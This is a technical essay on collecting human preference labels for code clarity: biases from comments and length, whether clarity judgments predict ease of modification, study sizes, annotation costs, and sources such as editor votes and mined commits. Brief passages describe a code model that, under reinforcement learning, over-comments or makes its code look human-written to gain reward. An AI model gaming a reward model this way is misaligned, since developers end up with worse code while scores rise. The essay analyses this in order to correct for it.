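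Estimating the effect of comments on annotators' judgments from ordinary pairs is risky because comments don't occur at random. In Chin and Holmes's data, Java methods without comments averaged 9.5 lines, those with one comment 17.2, and those with several 27.2. Programmers seem to comment the code that most needs explaining. Suppose that in every pair the commented program is 0.6 points less clear for this reason, and annotators give it a bonus of 0.85 points for its comments. They then rate it only 0.25 points higher than the other program. A regression without another measure of clarity would estimate the bonus at 0.25, and correcting for that amount would leave most of the bias in place.

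The error can also go the other way. If careful authors write both better code and more comments, so that the commented program is 0.6 points clearer, the estimate is 1.45. Subtracting this estimate penalises good authors for commenting. Arena, as the operator of Chatbot Arena is now called, warns of this kind of problem in a later analysis of emotional tone, because a positive tone may accompany better answers.

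Correcting for length can remove real signal even when the average effect of length is estimated accurately. Suppose annotators give the version of `overdue_total` with explicit steps 0.7 points more than the compact one because it is easier to check, and the padded version 0.2 points more than the compact one because it looks thorough. If both kinds of lengthening are equally common, a correction with a single length term subtracts the average, 0.45 points, for the two extra lines. The explicit version then leads the compact one by only 0.25 points, having lost almost two-thirds of an advantage it deserved.

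The best approach to comments is probably to subtract only the bonus for redundant ones, as measured by twins. Padded copies can be used in the same way to correct for length. Both corrections keep the credit that annotators gave useful comments and explicit steps for making the code clearer. But they assume that one value suits everyone, and Mokhova and colleagues' annotators disagreed most about commenting. If some annotators reward redundant comments and others penalise them, the builder should estimate a value for each person or group.

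### A code model that comments everything

If nobody corrects the bias, reinforcement learning amplifies it. Suppose a function has ten places where a comment could go, and the code model initially fills two of them on average. The reward model gives 0.85 points for each comment, useful or not. If the penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the initial model is 1, the trained model writes about four comments per function. With $\beta$ at 0.5 it writes about six, and at 0.1 it fills practically all ten places.

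Annotators would probably stop preferring more comments well before a function had ten. The reward model can learn this only if the dataset includes comparisons such as the same function with two, five and ten comments. If every pair compares a version with comments to one without, the labels don't show how many are too many. Developers can catch excessive commenting during training by tracking comments per line of code. If that ratio keeps rising along with the reward, they should ask programmers to compare the new programs with copies that have fewer comments.

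Excess comments also take up readers' attention. In Abdelsalam and colleagues' experiment, when nearly every line had a comment, 23% of the students' fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) fell on comments. Programmers also often neglect to update comments when they change code, according to earlier research that Abdelsalam and colleagues cite. Suppose the company decides that an invoice due today counts as late. A programmer changes `<` to `<=` and the tests pass, but anyone who reads the old comment above the line will still think the invoice is not late yet.

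## Whether judgments made while reading match the difficulty of changing code

A programmer who trusts an outdated comment discovers the problem only when changing the code. Annotators read two versions and choose one without changing either. Preference datasets therefore depend on the assumption that the version annotators call clearer is also easier to change. If this is wrong, a code model's clarity scores can keep rising while the people who maintain its code save no time.

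Using clarity judgments to predict how easily code can be changed assumes that readers understand the code that feels clear to them, and that understanding it makes changes faster or more often correct. If felt clarity correlates with tested understanding at 0.5, tested understanding correlates with success at changing code at 0.5, and nothing else connects felt clarity to success, then felt clarity correlates with success at only 0.25.

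Many studies test whether confident people do better than hesitant ones. Anyone training a reward model needs to know instead whether the version of a program that people call clearer is easier to change than the other version. An expert may be more confident and more successful than a beginner on every program and still be unable to tell which of two programs is easier to change.

### Felt clarity and tested understanding

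*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested the first link with 50 students and 13 professional developers, who tried to understand Java methods from ten real projects. Most methods had between 30 and 70 lines. Participants could open the code that a method called and search the web, and then clicked either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". Those who claimed to understand it answered three questions with the method hidden: what a name meant, what a call to another part of the project did, and why the method used an external component.

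Participants claimed to understand the method in about 69% of the 444 attempts. In about 20% of all attempts, they claimed to understand it but then got at most one answer right, so roughly three in ten claims were wrong by this standard. If understanding requires three right answers, as in De Silva and colleagues' count from the same experiment, about three-quarters of the claims were wrong.

Spending longer on the code didn't always help. Participants spent about six and a half minutes on one method from an expense-tracking app, and two of them still wrongly believed they had understood it.

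In an example from the paper, four lines of code look up the cookies for a web address and attach them to a request. The names are good and the lines are short, so most programmers would call the code readable. But someone who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the lookup might fail, return nothing or have side effects, and a programmer who has to change those lines needs to know.

The experiment could detect only overconfidence. People who clicked "I cannot understand the method" got a score of zero without seeing the questions, so nobody knows how many of them understood more than they thought.

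Feitelson doubts that questions about a name or the purpose of a call show whether someone fully understands the code. One question asked what "CMS" stands for, but a programmer could fix a bug in the method without knowing that. Feitelson also distinguishes several levels of understanding. For example, someone can follow a function line by line to work out what it prints for one input without knowing what it is for. Part of the gap between how well programmers feel they understand code and how well they do on tests may therefore come from the tests.

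The scores also depended on the reader at least as much as on the code. The average variance was 0.13 among different people's scores on the same method and 0.12 among one person's scores on different methods. How clear the code seems to a single annotator is thus weak evidence of how well the next reader will understand it.

Formulas did no better, as none of the 121 measures that Scalabrino and colleagues tried correlated more than weakly with how well people felt they understood code or how well they did when tested on it. An earlier paper with the same title, *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, describes a method that sets up two buttons in a window. A readability model scored it 0.14, which means unreadable, yet everyone who saw it said they understood it, and they answered about two of three questions correctly on average.

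Some evidence suggests that ratings and understanding change together. Wyrich and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Cognitive Complexity, a score calculated from a method's syntax, reliably predicted both how long people needed to understand code and how they rated it. But in Wyrich and colleagues' own experiment, a made-up score changed the ratings without a detectable change in understanding.

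### Students who extended their own programs

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) followed 54 computer science students from writing a program to changing it. The students first built a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe. A random half worked with a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then rated how well they understood their code and how easily they could extend it, and answered 12 questions about it.

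In the last part, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, color the symbols, and add a reset button. They all used the limited chatbot for this. Only 16% had expected such a task.

The agent users finished the first task faster and more accurately than the chatbot users, but did much worse on the questions. On the extension task, they scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. So the study found no sign that weaker understanding made the agent users worse at extending their code, but it was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction.

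Balepur and colleagues attribute this result to two effects that cancel out. In their statistical model, starting from a more complete game raised the agent users' extension scores by about 18 points, and poorer understanding lowered them by about 20. The explanation is plausible because students with a broken game had to repair it before extending it. However, students weren't randomly assigned to understand their code well or badly, so the estimated effect of understanding is less reliable than the comparison between the groups.

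The four types of question suggest another explanation.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is in it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap was in recognizing which snippet was their own, which is easier for someone who typed it. The groups were practically equal on the last question, which is the closest to maintenance work. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this question may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. If the second explanation is right, agent users may have lost less of the understanding needed to change code than their overall scores indicate.

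The students' own ratings were fairly accurate. Across both groups, the published regressions imply a correlation of about 0.58 between students' self-rated understanding and their tested understanding, and about 0.47 between how easy they thought their code would be to extend and how well they extended it.

This is the most encouraging result for clarity judgments so far, but unlike annotators, the students had just spent up to 50 minutes on the code they rated, and anyone whose game didn't work knew it. Each student also had their own program, so the correlations may partly reflect differences in skill. The measure of success was how many requirements the students met, which doesn't show how much effort that took.

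The ratings are also a reason to ask annotators separately whether they understand the code and whether they could easily change it. Chatbot users gave an average of 4.2 out of 5 to the statement that they understood how their code worked, but only 3.2 to the statement that they could easily extend it.

### Changing someone else's code

Some older evidence supports the second link, from understanding code to changing it successfully. Feitelson describes an experiment by Shneiderman, more than 40 years ago, in which people who could recall a program better were also better at modifying it. Scalabrino and colleagues cite a study by Chen and others in which six graduate students did 44 maintenance tasks. Tasks took less effort when the code was better structured and organized and more self-descriptive. This comes close to comparing judgments of code with the effort of changing it, but six people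 are too few to separate the effects of code quality from those of their own habits and skills. No larger experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare clarity ratings with modification times.

A more recent experiment found signs that code that is easier to change can be harder to understand. *An Experiment on the Effects of Modularity on Code Modification and Understanding* (Tempero, Blincoe and Lottridge, 2023) gave 40 students a modification task on two designs, one more modular than the other. The students were more likely to complete the change in the more modular design, but they tended to understand it less well. The difference in understanding was only a trend, and students may have more trouble than professionals with code spread over many parts. Still, if annotators choose whichever version they understand better, their labels could train a code model to avoid modular structure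 that makes changes more likely to succeed.

The largest of these experiments, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), studied whether code written with an AI assistant is harder for the next developer to change. Most participants were professionals. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, with or without an assistant. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI, without being told which kind of solution they had.

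The median time was 136 minutes for code written with an assistant and 173 minutes for the rest. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the resulting code, measured by an automatic score, didn't differ significantly either.

Borg and colleagues calculated that their experiment would reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of about 0.66 standard deviations. They had planned for 128 participants in this phase, but only a third of the 225 developers they assigned to it submitted a working solution. The null result therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of code are equally easy to change. The experiment also didn't test clarity judgments, because no annotators compared the solutions. It is mainly useful here as a model for an experiment that includes those comparisons.

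The times were also hard to measure. Across both phases, about half of the participants didn't finish in one sitting, so Borg and colleagues mostly replaced their recorded times with the participants' own estimates. One developer passed the acceptance tests after two to four hours, then spent another eight to twelve improving the code, unsure whether the task required it. Another spent about six additional hours setting up the software environment. The time between first download and final submission therefore depends on setup problems and how much developers choose to improve the code, as well as on the difficulty of the change.

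Differences between people make such experiments harder still. Shape of Code's *Modular vs. monolithic programs* (2019), a blog post that reanalyzes old data, observes that results usually vary far more between programmers than they do with and without a given technique. It also discusses a case with an unusually large difference, four experiments in which Korson and Vaishnavi had seven people from industry and nine students change programs of about 900 lines, written either in modular form or as one block. An effect that large may show up with 16 people, but the choice between a nested `if` and an early skip probably has a much smaller effect.

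### Why reading and changing can favor different code

Here are two versions of `overdue_total` that show how the disagreement can arise.

```python
# Version A: the rule is written out
def overdue_total(invoices, today):
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if not invoice.paid and invoice.due < today:
            total += invoice.amount
    return total

# Version B: the rule is in the invoice class
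def overdue_total(invoices, today):
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if invoice.is_overdue(today):
            total += invoice.amount
    return total
```

An annotator who sees only these lines can check everything in version A, but in version B they have to trust `is_overdue` or look up its definition. Some annotators will prefer B because it reads almost like English, but those who want to know exactly what the function does have good reason to choose A.

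Suppose the company gives customers three extra days to pay. In version B, a programmer changes the rule once, in the invoice class. If the project follows the style of version A, the same comparison may also appear in the code for reminder emails, late fees and the monthly report. If there are six copies and the programmer has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Almost half the time, the company would end up with two definitions of "overdue", and annotators can't see this risk in either version of the function on their screen.

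The short reading leaves out what the ISO quality standard calls analyzability. Wyrich and colleagues quote the standard's definition, which includes how easily someone can assess the impact of a planned change and identify the parts to modify. Many experiments leave this out too. Feitelson points out that when a task asks people to change a given function, they don't have to find the right place or check for effects elsewhere.

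As with the two functions that count even numbers, the ranking depends on which change comes next. If the company wants to leave disputed invoices out of this total only, version A may be slightly quicker, because the programmer doesn't have to find out who else uses `is_overdue`. Suppose this local change takes 10 minutes in A and 12 in B, while the change to the payment rule takes 30 minutes in A and 10 in B. Version B then saves time on average if more than one in eleven changes concerns the rule. An annotator can't tell from reading the code how often the rule will change compared with this total.

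*Methodology for Assessing the State of the Practice for Domain X* (2021) proposes that, in experiments on scientific software, an expert list the changes that developers in the field are likely to need before anyone modifies the programs. The paper restricts the list to likely changes because, as Parnas and Clements argued in 1986, no design makes every change equally easy.

Code in a style that annotators use every day also feels easy to them, whether or not its structure makes it easy to change. Feitelson warns that a mismatch between the code's style and the reader's preferences can bias an experiment. Short names may have a similar effect. In Scalabrino and colleagues' data, people were slightly more likely to say they understood methods with shorter names (a correlation of −0.12 with average name length). But Wyrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Hofmeister and others in which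 professional C# developers found defects faster when names were whole words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. The two studies used different code and the correlation is weak, so this is only a hint that what feels easy can differ from what helps.

Programmers also don't need to understand a whole program to change part of it. Feitelson notes that they often read only as much as a task requires. One student in Balepur and colleagues' study found that comments made it easy to see where to add a feature, but still had trouble understanding the code as a whole. For small changes, code that helps a programmer quickly find the right place to edit may be more useful than code that is pleasant to read from beginning to end.

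### A study that would test the judgments

The most direct test is to have one group of programmers judge pairs of code samples and a different group change the code. Annotators would first say which of the two versions of `overdue_total` is clearer, as they would for the dataset. The researchers would then put each version into a copy of the same small project, randomly assign each developer to one copy, and give every developer the same request, such as adding the three extra days.

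The change request should come from a list that an expert wrote without seeing the annotators' choices. Otherwise the researchers could, even by accident, pick changes that suit the preferred version. The request should describe what the software must do without naming the function, so that developers also have to find the code to change. Hidden tests then check both the new behavior and the parts of the project that should have stayed the same.

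Borg and colleagues' difficulties suggest further precautions. Developers should receive a working environment and complete a short practice task before the clock starts. The clock should stop when the hidden tests first pass, so that optional improvements don't count. Tasks of 20 or 30 minutes fit in one sitting, while Borg and colleagues' took most people two hours or more. The study also needs a rule about AI tools. Balepur and colleagues considered a ban too hard to enforce, so they gave everyone the same restricted chatbot, which is a reasonable compromise. If the code's future maintainers will use agents, a second group should make the changes with one, because the result may be different.

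Researchers should analyze time and correctness separately. Feitelson describes an experiment in which readers took slightly longer on loops that count down than on ordinary loops, but made more errors on loops with an unusual start or end. A score that combines time and correctness would hide this difference. When someone fails, the analysis should treat the time they spent as a lower limit on the time they would have needed. Leaving failures out would favor a version of the code that only the fastest developers manage to change.

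### How many developers it takes

Programming times are lopsided, because a few people take several times as long as everyone else. Researchers therefore usually compare the logarithms of the times. Assume that log times have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.6, which means that about two-thirds of developers take between 0.55 and 1.8 times as long as a typical one. If the less clear version takes 20% longer, the difference in log time $\delta$ is ln 1.2, or 0.182. The number of developers for each version is then

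$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.36}{0.182^2} \approx 170$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting smaller differences takes far more people.

| Extra time with the less clear version | Developers per version |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 620 |
| 20% | about 170 |
| 50% | about 35 |

The last row is close to the size of Borg and colleagues' experiment, which had 40 and 35 people in its two groups. The assumed standard deviation of 0.6 may be too low. If log times follow a bell curve, the confidence intervals for Borg and colleagues' median times imply about 0.67, which raises the number of developers needed per version to detect a 20% difference from 170 to about 210. Correctness is no easier to measure, since telling a success rate of 80% from one of 90% takes about 200 developers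 per version.

So a test of a single pair needs about 340 developers, and a preference dataset has thousands of pairs. The practical solution is to pool the results of many pairs and ask whether the versions that annotators preferred are faster to change on average. With $P$ pairs and $m$ developers per version, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}+\tau^2\right)$$

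where $\tau$ is how much the true difference varies from pair to pair. If $\tau$ is 0.2, detecting an average difference of 20% takes the following numbers.

| Developers per version | Pairs | Completed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 360 |
| 2 | 95 | 380 |
| 10 | 27 | 540 |

Using many pairs with few developers each is better than using few pairs with many developers each. Adding pairs reduces both terms in the formula and covers more kinds of code, while adding developers per version reduces only the first term.

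Each developer can work on several pairs but should see only one version of each, because solving the first would make the second easier. If each developer gets the preferred version in half their tasks and the other version in half, differences in general speed cancel out. The order of the tasks should also be random. If differences in general speed account for half the variance in log time, 95 pairs are enough with one developer per version. That requires 190 completed changes, which 48 developers could make by doing about four each.

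A pooled result can show whether the versions annotators prefer generally take less work to change, but not whether the label on any particular pair is right. With a larger sample, researchers could test this separately for names, structure and comments. They could also check whether stronger preferences go with larger savings in work. If versions that win 90% of the votes are no faster to change than versions that win 60%, the votes probably reflect taste.

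If the average difference is close to zero, the confidence interval matters more than the p-value. An interval from 5% slower to 5% faster would show that the preferences have little to do with the effort of making these changes. An interval as wide as the one in *Echoes of AI* would not settle whether the two are related.

### Asking for the judgment after a small edit

Annotators can work with the code before they judge it. An annotator might make the same small change to both versions, run the tests, and then say which version was easier to change. This takes perhaps ten minutes, instead of one or two for reading alone. A failed test also reveals a misunderstanding that would otherwise have affected the label.

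When an annotator makes the same change to two versions of the code, the second will usually feel easier because they already know what to do. Randomizing the order removes this advantage on average. Using two different changes of similar size, and swapping which version gets which, would reduce it further. Annotators need to edit both versions, because if they edit one and only read the other, they might prefer the one they know better or rate it lower because of the effort it took.

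The experiments with made-up difficulty scores and Abdelsalam and colleagues' experiment with comments showed that people can still be biased when they work with code. A small edit also shows the difficulty of only one change, usually a local one, so it wouldn't reveal the six copies of the payment rule unless the task required finding them.

Having annotators edit the code is most useful on a random sample of the pairs. Annotators first choose the clearer version by reading, then make the edit and choose again. Suppose 300 annotators do this on pairs where one version writes out a rule and the other calls another method for it, and 60 of them change their minds. If 40 switch to the version with the call and 20 switch away from it, chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p ≈ 0.01). The dataset builder would then know that quick readings undervalue such calls, and could collect labels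 for these pairs after an edit while still using quick readings for names and layout. But some annotators may stick to their first answer to appear consistent, so a separate group should judge the same pairs only after editing.

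## What the judgments cost, and cheaper substitutes

A judgment that takes ten minutes of editing costs several times as much as one that takes two minutes of reading. Before deciding how many of each to buy, a dataset builder needs to know their prices and whether signals that programmers already produce in their work could replace some of them.

### The price of a usable pair

The price of a pair depends on six quantities:

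$$\text{price} = \frac{k\,\big(t\,w\,(1+c)+s\big)}{y}$$

Here $k$ is the number of votes per pair, $t$ the hours per judgment, $w$ the hourly pay, $c$ the extra share of judgments that go to repeated and hidden pairs, $s$ the cost of screening per judgment, and $y$ the share of pairs that remain at the end.

This estimate assumes that experienced engineers earn $75 an hour, equivalent to a salary of $150,000 for 2,000 working hours, though contractors may well charge more. If reading and judging a pair takes two minutes, each judgment costs $2.50, or $2.75 with 10% more pairs added for checking. If the builder pays every applicant for a half-hour trial and half of them pass, finding each annotator costs $75, which adds $0.25 per judgment if each annotator goes on to judge 300 pairs. The total is then $3 per judgment, or $9 for three votes on a pair. If annotators report bugs in a tenth of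 the pairs and the builder drops those, each usable pair costs $10, excluding pay for the staff who prepare the code and check the work.

Liu and colleagues kept only 145 of their 309 general-preference tasks, so the last term, $y$, was 0.47. At that rate the $9 pair costs $19. Using soft labels saves money and preserves information because it keeps the contested pairs.

### Six dollars or 47 cents

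Published prices differ by more than a factor of ten. For CodePrefBench, Liu and colleagues report that each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes per task, or 23.4 person-minutes for three developers. They estimate the cost at about $6.10 per task, based on California's minimum wage. In the Darmstadt study, Mokhova and colleagues planned for about 90 pairs an hour at €14 an hour, which works out to about 40 seconds and €0.16 per judgment, or about €0.47 for three.

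The hourly rates are similar, so nearly all of the gap in cost comes from time. Liu and colleagues' developers took almost 12 times as long per judgment as the Darmstadt annotators, and their slowest 1% of judgments took 26 minutes or more. In their notes, they mention testing programs by hand to see which was correct. The Darmstadt annotators had no right answer to find, and the screen showed them how the two versions differed, so they could answer without working out what either program did.

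The 7.8-minute average may leave out the tasks on general preference. Liu and colleagues give separate times for correctness (6.8 minutes) and for efficiency and security (9 minutes), and weighting these by the number of tasks of each kind gives exactly 7.8. Nobody seems to have published a time for careful judgments of clarity without hints. Two minutes for a short function is a guess that falls between the times in the two studies.

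The €0.47 also leaves out screening. Mokhova and colleagues paid €28 an hour for a 15-minute qualification task, or €7 per person. The 73 people who passed cost €511, which adds about 17 cents to each of the 2,944 pairs. Applicants who failed would add more. Written reasons were far more expensive. At six reasons an hour and pay of about €15 an hour, each reason cost about €2.50, so the reasons for 514 snippets would have cost nearly as much as all 8,832 ratings.

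The next table shows what three votes cost at $16 an hour, roughly the rate in both studies, and at the assumed $75. It excludes the cost of screening, checks and discarded pairs.

| Task | Minutes per judgment | Three votes at $16 an hour | Three votes at $75 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a preference, with the difference explained | 0.67 | $0.53 | $2.50 |
| Read two short functions and compare their clarity | 2 | $1.60 | $7.50 |
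| Work out which program is correct, faster or safer | 7.8 | $6.24 | $29.25 |
| Make a small edit to both versions, then judge | 10 | $8.00 | $37.50 |

Experienced engineers may be needed for only some of the judgments. Nearly any programmer can say whether descriptive names are clearer than single letters, so a builder can save the $75 annotators for questions about structure and how well code fits a project.

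### More votes or more pairs

Suppose the budget allows 600 judgments, or $1,800 at $3 each. The builder can collect one vote on each of 600 pairs or three votes on each of 200. If each annotator has a 77% chance of picking the version that most programmers prefer, the first option yields 600 labels, of which about 462 are right. The second yields 200 majority labels, of which about 173 are right.

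For training, the larger set is usually better despite its 138 wrong labels. A reward model doesn't learn each pair separately. It learns what programmers think of early skips from all the pairs that contain one, and random errors partly cancel out. Extra votes on the same pair partly repeat each other, and the factor by which this reduces their value is

$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two votes on the same pair. Say that 67% of programmers prefer the early skip on average, but that this share varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Then $\rho$ is 0.15²/(0.67 × 0.33), or about 0.1, and the factor for three votes is 1.2. The 600 votes on 200 pairs tell the builder as much about the average preference as 500 votes on separate pairs would. They also cover a third as many pieces of code.

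The comparison changes if the pairs themselves are expensive. Let $F$ be the cost of preparing one pair and $c_v$ the cost of one vote. The number of votes per pair that gives the most precise average for the money is

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{F}{c_v}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.1, this is three times the square root of $F/c_v$. That gives one vote for a pair that a model rewrites and a test suite checks for 30 cents, three for a pair that costs $3 to prepare, and six for a repository change that costs $12 to set up and test.

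Several votes per pair are also better when the individual label matters. A perfect model would be marked wrong on 23% of pairs in a test set with single votes, but on only 13% if each label were the majority of three. Single votes also can't show how much annotators disagree about particular pairs. One compromise is to divide the 600 judgments so that 450 pairs get one vote each and another 50 get three.

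If the builder only needs majority labels, the third vote is often unnecessary. Two annotators who are each right 77% of the time agree on 65% of pairs, and a third vote can't change the majority for those. Collecting a third vote only when the first two disagree gives the same majority labels with an average of 2.35 votes per pair, so 600 judgments cover about 255 pairs instead of 200. To train on soft labels with this method, the builder should use each vote as a separate example. Averaging the votes within each pair first would raise the apparent preference from 77% to 80%, because every pair whose first two votes agree would count as unanimous.

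### Which pairs are worth a vote

The information a vote provides about the gap between two versions' scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that an annotator chooses a given version. This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.19 at 75% and only 0.01 at 99%. If half of the 600 votes go to pairs at 99% and half to pairs at 75%, the votes on the 99% pairs provide about 5% of the information. Cutting those 300 votes to 30 would save $810 and lose less than 5% of the total information.

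The builder doesn't know $p$ in advance, but can estimate it with a reward model trained on the first few hundred votes. A prediction near 50% may mean that the training data included too little similar code, or that the two versions are equally clear, in which case more votes would improve the model little. Training several reward models on different parts of the data helps distinguish these cases. A pair is probably worth a vote if their predictions range from 20% to 80%, and is more likely a tie if they all predict about 50%.

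Builders should still collect some votes on randomly chosen pairs, including those the reward model predicts confidently. A model that has learned a large bonus for comments will confidently predict that people prefer the commented version, and a builder who skips such pairs will never collect the votes that could correct it.

### Choices made inside an editor

Some programmers compare code without pay because the comparison is part of a tool they want to use. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code that suggests how to continue the code a programmer is writing. The extension shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the upper one and Shift+Tab the lower one, and each acceptance counts as a vote. In return, users get only free access to the models.

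In three months the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions to 1,642 users, who cast 11,604 votes, or about one for every 390 suggestions. If we assume a suggestion costs a tenth of a cent to generate, each unpaid vote costs about 39 cents in computing. Users were also less likely to accept either suggestion when they had to wait longer, so slower suggestions yield fewer votes.

The advantage of these votes over paid ones is that the voters know the project, the task and the surrounding code, and many of them will have to maintain what they accept. But a vote shows only that the programmer wanted to continue with that suggestion, perhaps because it had the right function call or needed the least correction. The median time to vote was 7 seconds, which is enough to see whether a few lines look right but not much more.

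Position had a strong effect too. Users chose the upper suggestion 86% of the time. They took a median of 6 seconds to choose it and 9 seconds to choose the lower one, so Chi and colleagues conclude that they weren't pressing Tab automatically. The extension put the suggestions in random order, so neither model gained an unfair advantage, but the bias still makes the votes much less informative. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an 86% preference between equally good suggestions is equivalent to a bonus of 1.8 points for the upper position. A suggestion that is 1 point better then wins 94% of the time from above but only 31% from below. Overall it wins 63% of the time, compared with 73% if there were no bias. Adding a term for position to the formula recovers the 1-point difference, but each vote then carries about two-thirds of the information that an unbiased one would.

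Chi and colleagues ranked ten models by these votes. The ranking correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding questions and at most 0.10 with three benchmarks that score models automatically. The votes therefore probably measure something that tests miss, but the data don't distinguish clarity from convenience. Someone building a reward model would also need the code behind each vote, which users can refuse to share. Chi and colleagues released only a small set of examples, checked by hand for sensitive information.

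They suggest that future work record how long accepted code persists. This would come closer to measuring maintainability, though code can also survive because programmers are afraid to change it.

### Themis: labels from commit history

Commit histories contain far more comparisons than any editor extension has collected. When a developer commits a cleaner version of a file, the old and new versions form a pair, and the builder can label the new one as preferred without asking anyone. *Themis*, which Paul and colleagues published in May 2026, is an open project of this kind. They describe its training set of more than 350,000 pairs as the largest open collection of code preferences so far.

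Paul and colleagues first searched public GitHub archives for commits that changed a single file in an openly licensed project. They used language models to generate search terms for each of five qualities: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability together. The terms for the last included "code smell", "dead code" and "reduce nest". They then trained small classifiers on the matching commits and used the classifiers to find more commits of the same kind. From these, they kept the ones that belonged to merged pull requests in reasonably active projects and that nobody had later reverted.

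Next, several large language models graded each change from 1 to 5 on whether it improved the quality in question and changed little else. Paul and colleagues used the models' consensus to remove commits with mixed or unclear purposes. Finally, a model wrote a task description that either version of the code could plausibly satisfy, since commits don't come with one.

The grading prompt identifies the old and new versions and includes the developer's commit message, hints that a builder should hide from human annotators. It also includes a warning that the message may be inaccurate, and a strict grader can reject a bad change. But if the old version was clearer, the pair is removed from the dataset instead of being given the opposite label, so the newer code is the preferred version in every remaining commit pair.

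Model-based filters can also accept too much. In a similar earlier project, Liu and colleagues had Llama 3 70B examine 22,469 Python commits, and it turned 91.9% of them into preference pairs. It's hard to believe that nine out of ten commits make code clearly better in some respect. In the same paper, the best language model agreed with developers on 71.7% of the 145 preference pairs, even though none of those pairs had conflicting votes. These models date from 2024, and current ones may judge better. More recently, Mokhova and colleagues found that gpt-5-mini used the rating scale much as the experts did overall but often differed from them on individual pairs.

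Only 126,586 of the 350,000 training pairs in *Themis* come from commits, and these cover all five qualities. Most of the rest come from collections built for other purposes, such as code search and programming contests, or from models that inserted bugs into working code. The number of pairs about clarity is therefore much smaller than the total.

Paul and colleagues trained reward models of six sizes on this data with a Bradley-Terry loss. For most examples, an instruction specified which quality to score. They tested whether each model scored the preferred version higher. These are the results for readability and maintainability, where guessing would give 50%.

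| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Themis, largest | 32 billion | 87.6% |
| Themis, medium | 8 billion | 86.1% |
| Themis, smallest | 0.6 billion | 78.8% |
| Athene, a general reward model | 70 billion | 75.5% |
| Themis, medium, trained only on readability and maintainability | 8 billion | 71.1% |

Athene was the best existing model on this test, and the smallest Themis model beat it with less than a hundredth of the parameters. The last row shows that pairs about other qualities helped too, although that model also had much less training data. This is a reason for a builder with little money to add cheap pairs about speed or security to a small set about clarity.

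Of the 1,499 test pairs for this quality, 1,371 are commits that went through the same mining and model-based filtering. The other 128 are fixes for maintainability problems that CodeQL, a code-checking tool, had detected. Nobody asked programmers which version was clearer, so the 87.6% accuracy measures how well the model predicts which version came later, among changes that language models classify as improvements.

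This also gives Themis an advantage over Athene, which didn't learn from pairs of this kind. The test commits come from different projects and later years than the training commits, so memorization can't explain the 12-point gap. But a model can still learn general patterns in such commits, or the biases of the models that filtered them. Suppose programmers would prefer the newer version in 80% of the test pairs, and the reward model's errors are unrelated to theirs. The model would then agree with programmers only 73% of the time (0.876 × 0.8 + 0.124 × 0.2). The real figure could be higher or lower, and a few hundred human votes on these pairs would be enough to estimate it.

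### Decisions to merge

A maintainer who decides whether to merge a change has to live with the result, so their decision should be stricter than an annotator's. METR's study supports this, since the maintainers' rejection rate stayed high even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. But such reviews are expensive. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. If each review took half an hour at $75 an hour, again an assumption, the whole set would cost about $11,100, or $37.50 per yes-or-no decision, compared with $10 for a pair with three votes.

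The merge decision also combines correctness, usefulness and clarity, so a maintainer may reject very clear code because the project doesn't need it. A builder who pays for reviews should ask reviewers for the main reason behind each decision, and whether the code would be clear enough to merge if it did what the project needed.

Past merge decisions cost almost nothing to collect, but they are much harder to interpret. Many depend on who or what wrote the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) finds that attributes of the submitter explain merge outcomes better than any other group of features, for both humans and agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For refactorings, the kind of change closest to clarity, 146 respondents were less willing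 if an AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists maintainers' reasons for marking contributions as AI slop. Some reasons concern poor code, but others are that the contribution broke the project's AI policy, that the maintainer objected to AI on principle, or just that the change looked AI-generated.

A reward model trained on these decisions could learn to penalize code that looks AI-written, however clear it is. A code model would then get more reward for making its code look human-written.

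Acceptance can mean very little too. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that merged performance changes by agents had a median time to merge of just under two minutes (0.03 hours), compared with 2.65 hours for human ones. Hardly anyone can have reviewed the faster half of the agents' changes carefully. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 9 of 30 merged performance fixes brought no significant improvement or made the program slower. If maintainers merge changes without checking even a measurable speed gain, a merge is weak evidence that they checked clarity.

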